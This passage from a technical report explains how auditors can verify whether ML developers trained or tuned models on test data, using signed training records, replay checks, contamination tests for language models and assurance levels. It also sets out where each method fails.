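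To make a parameter sketch, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix and hashes the result. For example, if a row has two weights and the random matrix is the single column $(0.6, 0.8)$, changing either weight alone always changes the result. Adding 4 to the first and subtracting 3 from the second leaves it the same, because $0.6\times4 - 0.8\times3 = 0$. In general, if the random matrix has $l$ columns, a developer who alters a row must change at least $l+1$ of its weights to avoid detection.

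The program also replays about 1% of the updates. It chooses them using the finished record, so the developer cannot know in advance which ones it will check. If a developer falsifies 300 updates, the chance that the program selects none of them is about 5%. In experiments on a language model with 100 million parameters, this rate of checking almost always caught false data in the amounts that earlier research suggests could do harm.

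However, adapting a model to a test set can take very few updates. One pass over 1,000 photographs in batches of 200 takes five updates, and there is a 95% chance that the program checks none of them. An auditor should ask for a replay of every update in such a short run, which would take little computation. The mathematical guarantee is also weak against a developer who alters the parameters in a way that preserves the sketch. For a replayed update, the certificate proves the value of only one randomly chosen parameter, which in a large model is unlikely to be one of the altered ones.

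An auditor can use the records to check whether a particular text was in the training data. For each batch, the program stores a hash of every fixed-length run of tokens. The auditor can hash a test question in the same way and search the records for matches. If there are none and the records are genuine, the recorded training did not include the question in exactly those words, though it may have included a paraphrase, which would have different hashes.

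For a model with 2.02 billion parameters trained on two graphics processors, keeping the records multiplied training time by at most 1.19 and memory use by at most 1.11. An auditor can check the records one at a time on a single processor core, without storing the whole chain.

The main weakness is the program that signs the records. It runs on the developer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour, copy its code or modify it unnoticed. They disguise the code to make this difficult, but this gives less assurance than a separate secure chip. The auditor also has to know where the model came from. A developer could secretly adapt a public model to the test inputs before starting to record, and every later record would still be valid. The auditor should therefore compare the initial parameters with those of the public release.

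### Gaps in the records

The table shows what each method can establish about three uses of test inputs that a developer might leave out of a data-access statement.

| Method | Normalisation statistics | Updates during the test | Choices made after seeing the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequestered test set | Prevents the developer from fitting them to the test inputs in advance | Does not prevent them | Prevents them before release, and the log reveals repeated scoring |
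| Attested evaluation | The hash covers stored values, but new ones may replace them during the test | Does not prevent them unless the scoring code resets the model | Prevents them only if the inputs were secret beforehand |
| Replay of a transcript | Covers them if the checkpoints include them | Does not cover updates on a live stream | Does not reveal them |
| Signed training records | Cover them if the recorded state includes them | Do not cover them at present | Do not reveal them |

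Normalisation statistics are easy to overlook because common software, such as PyTorch, stores them separately from the learnable parameters. A record that covers only the parameters will still match after a developer has recomputed the statistics on the scored inputs. The auditor should also compare the statistics on their own. In Choi and colleagues' method, the auditor measures the total difference between two sets of parameters, and a change to only a few values could be too small to notice.

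Liu and Sharma's approach could in principle also record updates during testing, because it works for any update that depends only on declared inputs and the current state. In an enclave, the auditor's scoring code could hash the model's state before and after each batch, and a changed hash would show that the model had adapted.

The last column of the table is the hardest to fill with records. A developer can train ten models honestly, keep a valid transcript of each, and sell the one with the best test score. Choi and colleagues' seed includes a number that developers can choose freely so that they can run several experiments. An auditor would therefore need a list of all the runs, including the abandoned ones. Even a complete list would not reveal that a developer had looked through the test photographs, noticed that many were dark, and darkened the source photographs to match, because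 the training records would correctly show only source photographs. Withholding the test inputs is the only method here that prevents this.

### Contamination tests

An auditor who has no records and no control over the inputs can look for signs that a language model has memorised a test set. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) does this using the order of the questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the test set should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to others, but a model trained on the published file may do so.

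The auditor divides the questions into groups of neighbours, for example 50 groups of 20. For each group $i$, the auditor calculates

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled order}),$$

where the average is over many random shuffles. A t-test then shows whether the average $s_i$ is above zero by more than chance would explain. The auditor needs the model's token probabilities, but not its parameters or training data.

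Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. They included each test set between one and 100 times. Their test gave overwhelming evidence that the model had trained on each of the seven sets that appeared at least ten times, but no evidence for the three that appeared once. In further experiments, detection became reliable at about four copies.

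Unlike most contamination tests, this one has a known false-positive rate, but only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. Numbered questions or neighbouring duplicates can cause a false alarm, so Oren and colleagues advise people who create test sets to shuffle the questions and state that they have done so. The auditor must also allow for the number of tests run. Among nearly 40 combinations of public models and benchmarks, the smallest p-value was 0.001, for the model Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. This is borderline evidence of contamination because it is the smallest of nearly 40 results, although it would be convincing from a single test.

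### How distribution shift causes false accusations

Other tests compare the suspect questions with questions that the model has not seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) evaluated three such methods, or close variants of them, on 25 models. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct. The paper did not evaluate the test based on question order, so this rate does not apply to that test.

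The first method, LLM Dataset Inference, scores each text for signs that the model trained on it, then checks whether the suspect texts score higher than a reference set. The reference set must come from the same distribution as the suspect texts, and the model must not have trained on it. With such a set, the method was right in 28 of 32 cases. Zarzecki and colleagues then applied it to OLMo 2, whose training data are public, using each benchmark's test questions as the reference for its training questions. The method correctly detected that the model had trained on the training questions of the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. But at all three model sizes, it also gave positive results for MMLU and DROP, a reading test, although the model had not trained on either.

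The likely cause is a shift between the two sets. If a benchmark's training questions are easier than its test questions or worded differently, they may appear more familiar to a model even if it was never trained on them. An auditor who compares a developer's June photographs with new ones from December could make the same mistake. The method also failed to detect actual training on MedQA in any of the seven medical models tested.

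The second method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, uses another language model to write the reference set, so the auditor doesn't need a natural one. When the writing model had only 2,000 documents to learn from, a classifier could tell its texts from the real ones without consulting the audited model, and these differences hid any sign of memorisation. The method was right in 12 of 32 cases, which is worse than chance. With a much better writing model, trained on far more text, it was right in 23.

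The third method, CoDeC, comes from *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025). It shows the model one example from a dataset before testing it on another example from the same dataset. The first example usually helps if the dataset is new to the model, but may not help, or may even interfere, if the model has memorised similar texts. The score is the share of texts for which the added example lowers the model's confidence. Zawalski and colleagues report that the score separated whole datasets used in training from unseen ones almost perfectly.

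CoDeC is much worse at separating two parts of the same dataset. In the first experiment by Zarzecki and colleagues, it flagged every training set and every matching test set, so half of its answers were wrong. Zawalski and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, because training on related texts also raises it. For example, training a model on some MMLU questions raised its CoDeC score on other MMLU questions. An auditor therefore cannot use the score to distinguish a developer who adapted to separate inputs from the target (level 2) from one who adapted to the scored inputs (level 3).

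In the 18 OLMo 2 cases, an auditor who always answered "not trained on this" would have been right 15 times, while LLM Dataset Inference was right 12 times and CoDeC 9 times. Zarzecki and colleagues used mostly default settings, and careful tuning might improve the methods. But they conclude that open records of the training data remain the best evidence, with statistical tests as a supplement.

### Negative results when only inputs were used

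A negative result from a contamination test is weak evidence even if the developer trained on complete questions and answers. Oren and colleagues note that failing to find contamination does not directly show its absence. Their experiments make it unlikely that a model that tests negative saw an exact copy of the test set ten times, but it could easily have seen one copy, or any number of paraphrases.

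A negative result from a contamination test is even weaker evidence that the test data wasn't used if the developer used only the inputs. Test-time reinforcement learning, for example, doesn't directly train the model to reproduce the questions, and the model can't learn their published order if the developer shuffles them or presents them one at a time. Contamination tests can also miss the use of test inputs for importance weighting or for choosing a threshold or checkpoint, as overlap statistics do.

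Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer used the test inputs, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate comes back negative. The chance falls to about 4% if the test catches 90% of such uses, but only to about 29% if it catches 10%. An auditor who reports a negative result should therefore state which uses the test could have detected and how often. Scoring the fixed model on fresh inputs, as described earlier, is more informative because it does not depend on how the developer used the old ones.

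### Matching the checks to the auditor's access

The checks an auditor can use depend mostly on what the developer allows. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* to describe how much confidence an audit can provide. They designed the levels for safety and security audits of leading AI companies as a whole, not just individual models. The last column of the table is a suggestion for applying the levels to the narrower question of which target data a developer used.

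| Level | Description by Brundage and colleagues | Possible evidence about data use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Behavioural tests, fresh or sequestered inputs, and contamination tests |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies, with more access to non-public information | Also experiment logs, training data and replay of selected segments |
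| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible; auditors take fewer assumptions for granted | Also attested evaluations and signed records of all known runs |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible; auditors can rule out significant deception | Also evidence that the developer had no unrecorded runs |

An auditor doesn't need a high AAL to score a frozen model on fresh inputs. The auditor needs more access when the buyer wants to know how the developer achieved the score, or when fresh inputs from the same target are no longer available. Reaching AAL-4 is especially difficult because signed records cover only the runs that someone chose to record. The developer could have tried ideas on the test inputs elsewhere and then recorded a clean final run.

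Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. For a frozen model, a new hash is a clear sign that the finding no longer applies. A system that adapts in use changes with every batch, so the auditor would have to define in advance which changes the finding covers, such as updates to normalisation statistics that are reset every morning.

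The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets an outside assessor of a high-risk system obtain full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and necessary. If the assessor is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run suitable tests itself. It can also request access to the model and its parameters if all other reasonable means have failed. Once the postponed duties apply, these powers could support many of the checks in this section. However, the Act requires an outside assessor for only some high-risk systems, including many medical devices, and providers of recruitment software can generally assess their own systems. A company that buys recruitment software should therefore put a right to audit in the contract and require the developer to keep the checkpoints and logs an auditor would need.
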